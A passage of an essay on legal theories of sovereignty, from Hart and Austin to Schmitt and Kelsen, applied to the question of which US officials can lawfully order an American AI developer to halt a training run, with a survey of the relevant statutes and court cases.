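Hart's replacement starts from a small community that has rules about violence, theft and promises, but no legislature, courts or officials. Its members would have no way to settle disagreements about what the rules were. They could not change a rule deliberately, but would have to wait for customs to drift. Arguments about whether someone had broken a rule might go on forever. Hart thinks that a community moves from custom to law when it adopts further rules about the rules it already has. Rules of change give someone the power to make new laws and repeal old ones. Rules of adjudication give someone the power to decide whether a person has broken the law. A rule of recognition fixes what counts as law.

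The rule of recognition is the last rule we reach when we ask what makes a law valid. Hart's example in *The Foundations of a Legal System* is a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council, which is valid because the council made it under powers from a ministerial order. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister the power to make it, and the statute is valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. If we ask what makes this last rule valid, there is no further rule to appeal to. Hart thinks the question is a mistake, like asking if the standard metre bar in Paris, which then defined the metre, was really a metre long. We can ask whether British courts and officials in fact use the rule to identify the law, and we find out by looking at what they do. We can also ask whether it is a good rule, but that is a moral question and the answer doesn't affect which rule they are using.

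For a country to have a legal system, according to Hart, two conditions must hold:

- People must generally obey the laws that are valid under the rule of recognition. They may do so for any reason, including fear or inertia.
- Officials must accept the rule of recognition, together with the rules of change and adjudication, as common standards for their own and each other's official conduct, and must criticise colleagues who depart from them.

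Ordinary people need not take the internal point of view. Hart admits that a society where only officials did so might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he thinks it would still have law. His conditions therefore do not protect against bad government. A legal system could meet both and still give officials unchecked power over AI developers, or the developers unchecked power over everyone else.

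### The last step for an American developer

Austin's test ran into difficulty at its last step, where it had to treat a Supreme Court ruling against a popular AI safety law as the citizens' own command. Hart has a simpler explanation. The ruling stands because other officials treat it as settling what the law is. Lower courts refuse to convict a developer under the struck-down law, and the department that was enforcing it tells its staff to stop. Members of Congress who hate the ruling start drafting a different bill instead of demanding that prosecutors keep enforcing the old law. Each of these officials expects the others to behave this way and would criticise any who didn't. None of them is obeying an order from the citizens of the states or anybody else, so Hart concludes that final legal authority rests on a practice among officials, rather than on the person or body Austin looked for.

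Someone in a particular office still has to order a company to stop a training run, and someone in another office may be able to cancel that order. The practice of officials determines whose order counts. It can also give final authority to different offices on different questions, which Austin's theory could not allow. American judges treat certain constitutional questions as "political" and decline to decide them, so the president or Congress has the last word on those questions. In some countries, courts have no power to strike down national statutes, and Hart gives Switzerland as an example.

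Final authority is less solid than it was in Austin's picture because it depends on a practice. The Supreme Court's decisions are final only as long as thousands of people continue to treat them as final. They usually do so without thinking, but when officials disagree about the ultimate rule itself, it is much harder to say who has final authority.

### Earlier critics

The legal historian Henry Maine (1822–1888) criticized Austin long before Hart did. Maine thought that lawyers could not do without Austin's definitions, but he wanted to check them against history. In *Lecture XII Sovereignty*, he accepts that every independent community contains an irresistible force, and that, at least in Western states, some person or body can usually direct it. He rejects the idea, which he attributes to some of Austin's disciples, that the sovereign directs this force by sheer will. In his view, only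 a mad despot could be that free of the influences that surround every ruler.

In his next lecture, Maine gives the example of Ranjit Singh, who ruled the Punjab in the early nineteenth century and seemed to fit Austin's idea of a sovereign exactly. He could have ordered almost anything, and his subjects knew that he might kill or mutilate them for the slightest disobedience. He took a huge share of their crops and raised great armies. Yet Maine doubted that he had ever issued a command that Austin would have called a law. His subjects lived by ancient customs, which families and villages enforced among themselves. Elsewhere in the same *Lectures on the Early History of Institutions*, Maine calls such states tax-taking empires and contrasts them with Rome, which also legislated and replaced local customs with its own rules.

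Austin could say that Ranjit Singh tacitly commanded the customs he left alone, but this reply saves the theory by making it compatible with anything a ruler does or fails to do. It supports Maine's worry that Austin's claims about sovereignty might be only verbally true when applied to every society in history. Hart reached a similar conclusion about tacit commands, but he took his examples from modern states, which undoubtedly have law, because a follower of Austin could always deny that societies like the Punjab did.

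The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) made a different objection to Austin in the Political Science Quarterly in 1894. Dewey thought that Austin had confused sovereignty with the organs that exercise it. Because Austin wanted the sovereign to be a determinate body, he had to set one part of society over the rest. But a legislature or an electorate is determinate only because wider social forces have made it so, and Dewey thought that sovereignty belonged to society as a whole. He was right that Austin's sovereign presupposes something it did not create, a point Hart would argue more precisely. Dewey's own answer is much less useful for working out who can stop a training run, because a whole society can't issue an order, while Hart's rules at least lead us to a particular office.

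### What survives

The simplicity of Austin's theory "continues to attract adherents", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in January 2026. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, offers the most persuasive recent defence in *The Force of Law* (2015). He concedes a good deal to Hart, agreeing that a law can exist without a threat behind it. But he thinks legal philosophers went on to neglect force simply because it isn't part of the definition of law. Not all birds fly, but an account of birds that left out flight would still miss something important. Nearly every real legal system relies heavily on force, and Schauer suspects this is because it has to.

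Schauer also doubts that many people obey the law because it is the law. Most of us refrain from murder for other reasons, so our restraint is little evidence that we do. We would have to look at cases where the law requires something that people neither want to do nor think right, and where they are unlikely to suffer for breaking it. Schauer thinks obedience is much rarer in those cases than Hart's followers assume. He extends the doubt to officials, who often face no penalty when they act illegally. Their voters tend to care more about whether a policy worked than whether it was lawful.

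That last point is serious for Hart, because his theory depends on officials who take the rules as standards. If they comply only while someone can punish them, the practice the legal system rests on is more fragile than it looks. But this doesn't vindicate Austin's idea of a sovereign, because force needs people to apply it. Hart noted that a ruler may be able to carry out threats against a whole population only if a good many people co-operate without being afraid. A marshal who seizes a company's computers has to know whose instructions to follow. If a judge and a cabinet secretary give him conflicting instructions, more force won't settle which of them has the right to instruct him.

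Hart seems right that final authority depends on rules, and that Austin was mistaken to look for a single unlimited sovereign. But Austin's question about whom people in fact obey survives rather well. Hart keeps it as the first of his two conditions for a legal system, since he agrees that no legal system exists where people generally ignore the law. That condition requires only that AI developers obey. A company's directors may think an export rule is foolish and illegitimate and comply only because they fear the penalties, and they will still have done everything the legal system requires of them.

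Hart also needs Austin's question because his definition of the rule of recognition seems circular. He defines the rule by the practice of officials, but the law normally makes someone an official, and the rule of recognition determines what the law is. One way out is to first find the people whose rulings and orders most of the population actually obeys, and then ask what rules those people share. A retired judge who kept issuing rulings might follow the Constitution scrupulously, but her practice would not count, because nobody would act on her rulings.

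Austin's question also covers power that has no legal basis, which Hart's theory was never meant to describe. When Dean Ball warned that developers now needed the government's approval in practice, whatever the executive order said, he was describing whom they had to obey. We would miss this if we looked only at which orders were valid. But if we looked only at obedience, we could not tell a company that was following the law from one that was afraid of the people in charge. We could tell them apart if a court ruled that the government had no power to hold back a model. A developer that had been following the law would feel free to release it the next day. One that still waited for the White House's approval might have its own doubts about the model, but if it had none, it would be treating the White House as the final authority despite the ruling.

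## Who decides when the rules run out?

Hart's account works well when officials agree about whose orders count. But they may disagree about who has the power to act, or face an emergency that no rule covers. For instance, a president might order a company to stop training a model when no statute mentions training runs and half of Congress thinks the president has no such power.

### When a court settles its own authority

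Hart takes up disagreement in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a later chapter of *The Concept of Law*, starting with the fact that a supreme court can be wrong without anyone being able to correct it. A cricket scorer with the final say might record a run when the batsman never moved, and the run would count. Hart argues that a final ruling can still be mistaken, because the scorer is supposed to apply a scoring rule that the players also know. If he regularly ignored the rule and the players accepted this, they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Similarly, a supreme court with the final say on whether a government may halt an AI developer is not free to decide as it likes.

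The question is harder when the ultimate rule is itself unclear. British courts accept that whatever Parliament enacts is law, and that no Parliament can stop a later one from repealing its statutes. Hart imagines a statute that requires the Engineers' Union to agree before any bill on engineers' pay, or any repeal of the statute itself, can become law. The statute might be an attempt to bind later Parliaments, which Parliament can't do, or only a change to the procedure for making laws, which it may be able to make. Hart thinks neither reading is right until somebody, probably a court, chooses one.

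A court may decide a question without clear authority to do so. If other officials accept the decision, people will say the court always had that authority. Hart thinks this may be a pious fiction and that, in such cases, "all that succeeds is success". In 1950 the English Court of Criminal Appeal ruled that it could depart from its own precedents where someone's liberty was at stake. Nobody could have said beforehand whether it had that power, but the ruling was accepted. Hart adds that courts can do this largely because of the prestige they have earned in the many cases where the rules are clear.

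Prestige may not be enough when the stakes are high. Hart mentions a South African dispute that nearly proved too divisive for any court. The South Africa Act of 1909 required a two-thirds vote of both houses of Parliament, sitting together, to remove the voting rights of non-white citizens in the Cape. In 1951 the government used ordinary majorities to move mixed-race voters to a separate roll, and the country's highest court struck the statute down. Parliament then passed a statute making itself a higher court and reversed the ruling, but the judges struck down that statute too. The government gave way, but then enlarged both the Senate and the court. In 1956 it won the two-thirds vote and the court upheld the result, so the voters lost their rights despite the two earlier rulings on who could change the law.

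### Schmitt and the exception

The German constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) thought that rules could never settle who has the last word. His book *Political Theology* (1922) begins: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he means a danger so extreme that someone suspends the whole legal order to deal with it. Schmitt sided with the Nazis in 1933 and publicly defended Hitler's killing of political opponents the following year, and scholars still disagree about how closely his earlier theory is connected with those choices. His argument goes roughly like this:

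1. Nobody can foresee every emergency, so no law can spell out in advance when one exists or what will end it.
2. Laws apply only when life is more or less normal, since no rule can be applied to chaos.
3. Someone therefore has to decide whether the situation is normal, and the most a constitution can do is say who.
4. If nobody can check that decision, the person who makes it can set the law aside, and is sovereign.

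The first premise is true, and AI is a good example. Legislators who wrote an emergency law for AI today would have to guess what models could do in two years. The second is true of a civil war, but most emergencies leave much of ordinary life intact. Schmitt himself said that not every emergency decree is an exception, because an exception requires unlimited authority. If a president halted one training run while the courts stayed open and elections went ahead, that would not be an exception in his sense.

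The step from the third premise to the fourth is much weaker. A law that can't describe future emergencies can still specify who may declare one, how long it lasts and who can end it. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution gave the president emergency powers but let parliament, the Reichstag, cancel the measures. Schmitt thought such controls made the question of sovereignty less pressing without removing it. What happened in July 1930 partly supports his view. When the Reichstag cancelled emergency decrees, President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued new ones. But he could do this only because the president, who used the emergency powers, could also dissolve the Reichstag, which supervised them. A constitution need not allow that, and some proposals, such as Bruce Ackerman's "emergency constitution", make the powers lapse unless the legislature keeps renewing them.

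Schmitt also argued that a legal rule specifies how to decide a case but not who should decide it. A rule that companies must withdraw dangerous models, for example, doesn't specify who judges the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* entry points out that modern legal systems contain other rules that establish who decides. A statute can give the decision to a particular official and let the company appeal to a particular court.

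### Kelsen's reply

Hans Kelsen (1881–1973), one of Schmitt's main targets, held that an official's competence to decide always comes from a norm, a rule about what ought to happen. He argues in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law* that giving an order does not by itself create an obligation, because nobody can derive what they ought to do from a fact alone. Hanging a convicted man is a punishment and not a murder because a judge ordered it. The judge acted under a criminal statute, and the legislature passed the statute under the constitution. The constitution may have replaced an earlier one by lawful amendment, but eventually we reach a first constitution that nobody had legal authority to make. Kelsen says that anyone who treats the rules made under it as law presupposes that people ought to obey it, and he calls this presupposition the basic norm. It differs from Hart's rule of recognition, which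 we can discover by watching officials.

In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen imagines a group that tries to replace a monarchy with a republic. If they succeed and people generally follow the new order, lawyers will presuppose a new basic norm, and the rebels will be the lawful government. If they fail, they have committed treason. Kelsen counts as a revolution any change of constitution that the old constitution did not provide for, even if the government itself carries it out without violence. By this definition, a president who permanently ruled by decree, with everyone's compliance, would have made a revolution. Kelsen held that a law is valid because a norm authorised it, and that general obedience is a condition of its validity but not the reason for it. He compares obedience to eating, which a man must do to stay alive but which is not the same thing as being alive.

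Schmitt complained that Kelsen solved the problem of sovereignty by denying that it existed. He had a point, since Kelsen can tell us which side in a revolution made the law only after one of them has won. But Schmitt has a worse problem, because he says the sovereign stands outside the normal legal order and yet belongs to it. If the sovereign belongs to it because the constitution gives him the power to decide, his authority comes from a norm, as Kelsen said. If he belongs to it only because he can suspend the law, he is hard to distinguish from a robber with a pistol, and Schmitt himself uses Rousseau's example of the robber to show that power proves nothing in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the whole legal order, and it would be implausible to say these countries have no law.

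### Law or politics as the restraint on presidents

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have revived some of Schmitt's ideas. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world. Posner, summarizing the book for The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes a system in which Congress and the courts play only a marginal role. He and Vermeule open the book by calling the legally constrained executive "a historical curiosity" (quoted in Healy 2011). They do not expect dictatorship, because they think politics restrains presidents better than law ever did. Presidents need public support and lose it if they seem to abuse their power. A reviewer in Law & Liberty therefore finds the book less alarming than its subtitle, since the president it describes is not really unbound.

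Political restraint works only if the public can tell a good decision from a bad one. Suppose a president says that a new model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but that the evidence is secret. The president could be saying this out of honest fear or to punish a company for criticising the government. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, call this a dilemma of credibility, since a well-motivated president has no simple way to prove good motives. Their remedies include voluntary steps, such as appointing members of the other party or handing the question to an independent commission, but a president with something to hide might decline to take them.

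David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks that law can govern emergencies too. *The Constitution of Law* (2006) draws mainly on British, Australian and Canadian cases to argue that judges, legislatures and governments can all help keep emergency power lawful. Dyzenhaus objects to legal "black holes", where officials act without any legal control. He worries even more about "grey holes", where the person affected gets some hearing but the official can still do almost anything, because the hearing makes arbitrary power look legal. Vermeule replied in a 2009 article that American administrative law is full of both and could not do without them. Courts ask whether an official acted reasonably, and they give officials a lot of leeway on that question in an emergency.

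Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial, under a statute passed after September 2001, is a useful test. The detainees could appeal to a special tribunal that saw the secret evidence and heard security-cleared lawyers on their behalf. A court could use the same arrangement to examine secret claims about an AI model. In December 2004 the country's highest court held that the detentions breached human rights, partly because the statute applied only to foreigners. The court could not strike the statute down, so the remaining detainees had to wait for Parliament, which in March 2005 replaced the detention power, then about to lapse, with a milder one.

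Posner and Vermeule could fairly say that this took more than three years and that politicians made the final decision. But the government had a very large majority in the House of Commons and could have tried to renew the detention power. The ruling seems to have made that much harder. Political restraints on presidents also depend on law more than their argument implies. Voters can punish a president only if the election takes place on time and officials count the votes honestly, and newspapers can expose a pretext only if the president can't shut them down.

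### The people as the last resort

The English constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey (1835–1922) thought that Austin had confused two kinds of sovereign. In *The Law of the Constitution* (1885) he called Parliament the legal sovereign, because courts apply whatever it enacts even if the voters dislike it, and the voters the political sovereign, because their will prevails in the end. This distinction explains why Austin wavered between the two. Dicey thought that Parliament's power had limits in practice. He quoted Leslie Stephen's remark that it could legally order the killing of all blue-eyed babies, but that legislators would have to go mad before they passed such a law, and subjects would have to be idiotic to submit to it.

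Dicey also addressed emergencies that no rule covers. An official who breaks the law to save the country remains liable in the ordinary courts unless Parliament later passes an Act of Indemnity excusing the act. The official can therefore act at once, but does not get to judge whether the act was justified. Dyzenhaus contrasted this tradition with Schmitt's in a 2006 article, *Schmitt v. Dicey*, on whether states of emergency fall inside or outside the legal order. The danger in Dicey's approach is that a legislature may excuse almost anything once the emergency has passed and nobody wants to revisit it.

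The United States has no legislature with Parliament's unlimited powers, so Americans who look for a sovereign usually turn to the people as the makers of the Constitution. The French clergyman Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès wrote the classic statement of this idea, *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789). The king had summoned the Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, and the three orders could not agree on how it should vote. Sieyès argued that none of them could settle the question, because a body that owes its powers to a constitution can't remake it. Only the nation could. He called the nation's power to make a constitution the constituent power, and the powers a constitution creates, such as those of a legislature, constituted powers. In his view, no existing procedure bound the nation, and it could act through representatives chosen for the purpose.

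If a nation can decide without any procedure, it is hard to know when it has decided. In June 1789 the commoners' deputies declared themselves the National Assembly, and later revolutionary governments ruled France by dictatorial means in the people's name. Schmitt called this "sovereign dictatorship" and thought it thoroughly democratic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no formal way to find out what the people want after the old constitution has gone and before the new one is in force. Lars Vinx, a legal theorist, concludes in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* that Schmitt's theory of popular sovereignty has anti-democratic implications, and that the president, Schmitt's preferred guardian of the constitution, would not adequately protect individuals and minorities.

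Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought at Harvard, gives the people a more orderly role in *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016). He starts by distinguishing sovereignty from government. Hobbes wrote in *De Cive* (1642) that a people who elect a king for life, and arrange to meet again when he dies, remain sovereign in the meantime, just as a king remains king while asleep, but that they lose their sovereignty if they can meet only when the ruler summons them. Tuck follows the idea through Rousseau to the constitutional referendum. Voters in Massachusetts rejected a proposed constitution in 1778, approved another in 1780, and then left others to govern under it. Unlike Sieyès, Tuck wants the people to vote on the constitution instead of leaving this to representatives.

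On Tuck's view, Americans who have never voted on a training run could still be sovereign over the officials who halt one, if they can change those officials' powers without the officials' permission. They come fairly close, since Article V lets the states demand a convention even if Congress opposes it, though none has ever met under that procedure. But Hart's objection to Austin's claim that the electorate is sovereign also applies here. The people need rules in order to vote, so they can't settle a dispute about those same rules by voting.

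### Dividing sovereignty

Perhaps no single body needs to be sovereign. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the US Supreme Court said that the national government and the states are each sovereign over the matters assigned to them. James Madison defended a similar division within the national government in *The Federalist* No. 51, where he hoped each branch's ambition would check the others. Bodin had thought divided sovereignty absurd. He argued that if a prince must consult the people before setting a law aside, sometimes the prince will rule and sometimes the people will, and nobody will be sovereign.

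Bodin described the result accurately, but it is less absurd than he thought. Bodies that share power can disagree for years, provided everyone knows what happens in the meantime. If the two houses of Congress disagree about a bill, it doesn't become law. This default often matters more than who has final authority. A deadlock between two bodies lets a training run continue if both must agree to stop it, but keeps the run from starting if both must approve it first.

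*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) adapts the idea of mutual checks to AI. It proposes spreading power among the people, the state, enterprises and advanced AI systems themselves. It treats AI systems as a fourth actor because of their effects on society, not because they are persons. Adding another actor makes the default even more important, because there are more ways to reach a deadlock.

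### An order without a clear statute

Suppose a future president orders a developer to stop a training run by midnight, citing a danger that officials refuse to describe in public. No statute clearly gives the president this power. The company stops the run and sues, and weeks later a court rules the order unlawful.

Kelsen would say that the order was never valid law unless some norm authorised it, and that the company's compliance did not make it valid. Hart would look at what other officials did next. If the government's lawyers told the company it could restart, he would say the court had final authority on the question. If no court had ever decided such a question, the court would have gained some of that authority because officials accepted its ruling. For Schmitt, a president who backed down would not be sovereign. If the president defied the court and soldiers kept the data centre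 closed, Schmitt would ask whether the president could set aside the rest of the law too. Kelsen would still call the defiance illegal, unless it became so general that the old constitution no longer described how the country worked.

Posner and Vermeule would doubt that the court would rule against the president while the danger looked real. They would expect the president to give way when the public, or the president's own party, came to think the danger was a pretext, so public opinion might predict the outcome better than the law. Dyzenhaus is more concerned with what the judges ought to do. He thinks they should demand reasons and, if necessary, examine the secret evidence in private. A follower of Dicey would let the president act first and ask Congress for approval afterwards, and the officials involved would be liable if Congress refused. In Tuck's view, the sovereign people would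 not decide this case, but they could amend the Constitution to grant or deny the power in future.

If sovereignty is divided, much depends on what the company did at midnight. Because it stopped training, the president got what the order demanded while the case lasted, even though the court eventually ruled against the order. If it had continued, the government would have had to go to court or send someone to shut the machines down, and the company might have finished the model before a final ruling.

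## Who can lawfully direct or halt an American AI developer?

As of December 2026, no federal official has a clear statutory power to order an American company to stop training an AI model inside the United States. Officials can interfere with nearly everything around the training run by restricting who uses the finished model, making the company fill government orders first, refusing to buy from it or taking it to court. Congress could forbid the run but has not. Some states and nonprofit groups are asking judges to limit training, but no judge has ruled yet.

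| Power | Who holds it | What it can compel | Does it reach training? | Speed | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses | Anything the Constitution allows, including a ban, a licence or seizure with compensation | Yes | Usually months or years, but days in a crisis | Courts, on constitutional grounds; a later Congress |
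| Export controls | Commerce Department | A licence before technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals, which can force a withdrawal | Only through foreign staff, or through chips and weights sent abroad | Immediate | The president; Congress; courts, on narrow grounds |
| Defense Production Act | The president and the agencies he chooses | Priority for government orders; information | Indirectly, by using up computing capacity | Days | Courts; Congress, which can let the Act lapse |
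| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, after declaring an emergency | A freeze or ban on dealings that involve foreigners | Only with a foreign connection | Immediate | Courts; Congress, subject to the president's veto |
| Government purchasing | The president and federal agencies | Contract terms, on pain of losing sales | Only if the company agrees to such terms | Days to months | Courts; Congress |
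| Executive Order 14409 | The National Security Agency and other agencies | Nothing; it invites up to 30 days' early access | Only if the company volunteers | Up to 30 days | The president, at any time |
| State safety laws | State attorneys general and agencies | Safety plans and incident reports | Some information about internal use | Hours to months | Courts; Congress, by overriding state law |
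| Injunctions | Judges, when someone sues | Possibly a stop to training or release | Possibly | Weeks to years | Higher courts; legislatures |

### Congress

Congress can regulate commerce between the states and with other countries, which gives it ample power over companies that sell AI nationwide. It could require a licence for large training runs, ban runs above a certain size or create an agency to decide case by case. Courts could strike down such a law only for violating the Constitution. If Congress acted in anger against a single company, the law might violate the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial.

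Congress can act fast when enough members agree. In 2022 it took less than a week to impose a labour contract on the freight railways and prevent a strike. It has not agreed on anything comparable for AI, though several bills are pending. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members, described the basic choice as whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or require tests of some models before release. For now, the executive branch has to work with statutes Congress wrote for other purposes.

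### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives officials their fastest power over a developer. Under the Act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security makes rules about which goods and technology may leave the country. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule change and invite comments, but the bureau can avoid this by sending an "is informed" letter requiring one company to get a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it wrote to Anthropic. Wilful violations of the Act carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

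How far such a letter can reach depends on what counts as an export. Sending a model's weights to another country is the clearest case. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts. It is much less clear that a customer in Lyon receives an export by typing a question into a model that runs on American servers. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and the customer never sees the model's weights or code. This uncertainty is one reason lawyers disagree about whether the June 2026 letter was lawful.

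An American team that trains a model in Texas exports nothing. The bureau could still disrupt its work by forbidding the company to share the weights with employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that this might exclude some of the researchers best able to fix a dangerous model. Training could continue without them, perhaps less safely. The bureau would have more power over a company that trained in a data centre abroad, because its chips and weights would have to cross the border.

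The president can have a letter withdrawn, but courts have less room than usual to intervene because Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. A company would have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, and both are harder to prove than a poor decision.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is better at making a company do something than at making it stop. Its central provision lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Presidents have interpreted national defence broadly. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) mentions uses that range from speeding up production of baby formula to keeping gas flowing to California's utilities. The government can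 also demand information under the Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers share safety test results, but President Trump repealed the executive order when he returned to office.

The Act's power to force a developer to remove a model's safety limits is doubtful. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had used it to compel a company to make a product the company considered unsafe. An administration that wanted to stop a training run might place so many priority orders for computing time that the developer had no machines left for its own work. Nobody has tried this with an AI company, and a court would probably ask whether national defence needed the computing time.

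The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most of the remaining powers are temporary. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone says agencies cannot award new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place orders under existing ones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap spending law that President Trump signed in September, moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026. Congress will probably extend it again. If it does not, the president will lose these powers without a vote to repeal them.

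### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, acting alone after declaring an emergency, block or forbid transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The threat behind the emergency must come largely from abroad. Most American economic sanctions rest on this Act. Foreign investors own part of several American AI developers, and a government lawyer might argue that this gives foreigners an interest in the models too. That argument would be weak if the danger came from the company's own work in California.

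Congress has also exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, from the Act. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. The Harvard Law Review suggests that the exemption might cover AI models and their answers. A judge might well hesitate to treat working instructions for a cyberattack like a film, but the exemption would give a developer a serious argument that export law does not offer in the same form.

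The Supreme Court has set another limit. In February 2025 President Trump began using the Act to impose tariffs, which no earlier president had done. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled six to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The majority noted that none of the specific actions listed in the Act, such as blocking and prohibiting, raises revenue. *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the six justices split evenly over the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. Chief Justice Roberts wanted to apply the doctrine, while Justice Kagan thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

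A developer could use both approaches against a president who claimed that an old statute gave the president power to halt training. Roberts also suggested, according to SCOTUSblog (2026), that courts should be sceptical when a president cites an emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress. Posner and Vermeule's view that courts play only a marginal role looks less plausible after this ruling. But lower courts found the tariffs unlawful in 2025 and left them in force during the appeal, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided. A developer that had to wait as long could fall behind its competitors even if it won its case.

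### When the president has no statute

A president who ordered a company to stop training an AI model might claim a power directly from the Constitution. The leading case on such claims is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that a stoppage would endanger American troops. He ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Two statutes allowed the government to seize property in some circumstances, but Truman had not followed either, and the government called the procedure in one of them too cumbersome for the crisis. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to seize the mills. Truman returned them the same day, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

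Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion, which courts now treat as the standard guide. He thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

- **Congress has authorised the act.** The president's power is then at its greatest, and the act is unlawful only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- **Congress has been silent.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on the urgency of events more than on abstract theory.
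- **Congress has opposed the act, openly or by implication.** The president can then win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson thought Truman had acted against the will of Congress, which had already set other procedures for seizing private property. An order to stop a training run would be harder to classify. The government would say that Congress had been silent, since no statute mentions training runs. The company could reply that Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953 and has considered many AI bills without granting a power to halt training. But Congress fails to pass bills for many reasons, so a bill's failure is weak evidence that Congress opposed it.

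Courts have sometimes treated Congress's silence as permission. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the president's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the hostage crisis settlement, although no statute expressly allowed it. In *Learning Resources* the majority called that decision "exceedingly narrow". The Court might still side with a president who had convincing evidence that a model would help someone build a biological weapon within days. It seems unlikely to accept a general power to supervise AI training that Congress never granted.

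The Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the two statutes that Truman passed over, still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. Those orders must be for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, so the Act is an awkward fit for a general-purpose model. The government would also have to pay for what it seized, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that Washington will avoid a formal takeover unless there is a crisis, and will tighten its control gradually through reporting rules, security requirements and military contracts.

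### Executive Order 14409 and the government as a customer

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 does not require developers to give the government early access to their models, though reports have differed on this. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework". The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may happen before the public launch. The period never starts if a company keeps a model for its own staff.

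The promise against mandatory licensing in section 3(c) only prevents anyone from reading that section as permission to create a licensing system. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could send its export letter ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, and a president can revoke it with a signature. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) concludes that mandatory approval before release would probably need legislation, except for companies that sell to the government.

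That exception covers companies that want federal business. Like any customer, a government can refuse to buy a model it has not tested, and its contracts can require testing or access to unreleased models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warns that officials might use the voluntary review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the thresholds are classified and officials can change the scope of review without public notice. The government can also try to stop its other contractors from buying a company's products, as the Pentagon did with its designation of Anthropic. Companies can challenge such decisions in court, but a court that finds a purchasing decision unlawful does not usually make the government sign a contract.

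### Free speech

The First Amendment limits all of these powers, but nobody knows how much of AI development it protects. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could make a similar argument, since weights are also software that people can study. The argument is weaker for a model that customers can only use through the company's servers, and weaker still for training, where the company has not yet communicated anything. A company could reply that the First Amendment also protects work done before publication, such as writing a book.

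Even if AI development counts as speech, a well-drafted safety law might be constitutional. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and gave considerable weight to the government's judgment about national security. The Constitution protects a company much more firmly when officials punish it for its opinions. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials may not coerce private firms into cutting ties with an organisation because of its views. The legality of an order to withdraw a model could therefore depend on evidence of whether officials feared a cyberattack or wanted revenge for criticism.

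### States, attorneys general and private lawsuits

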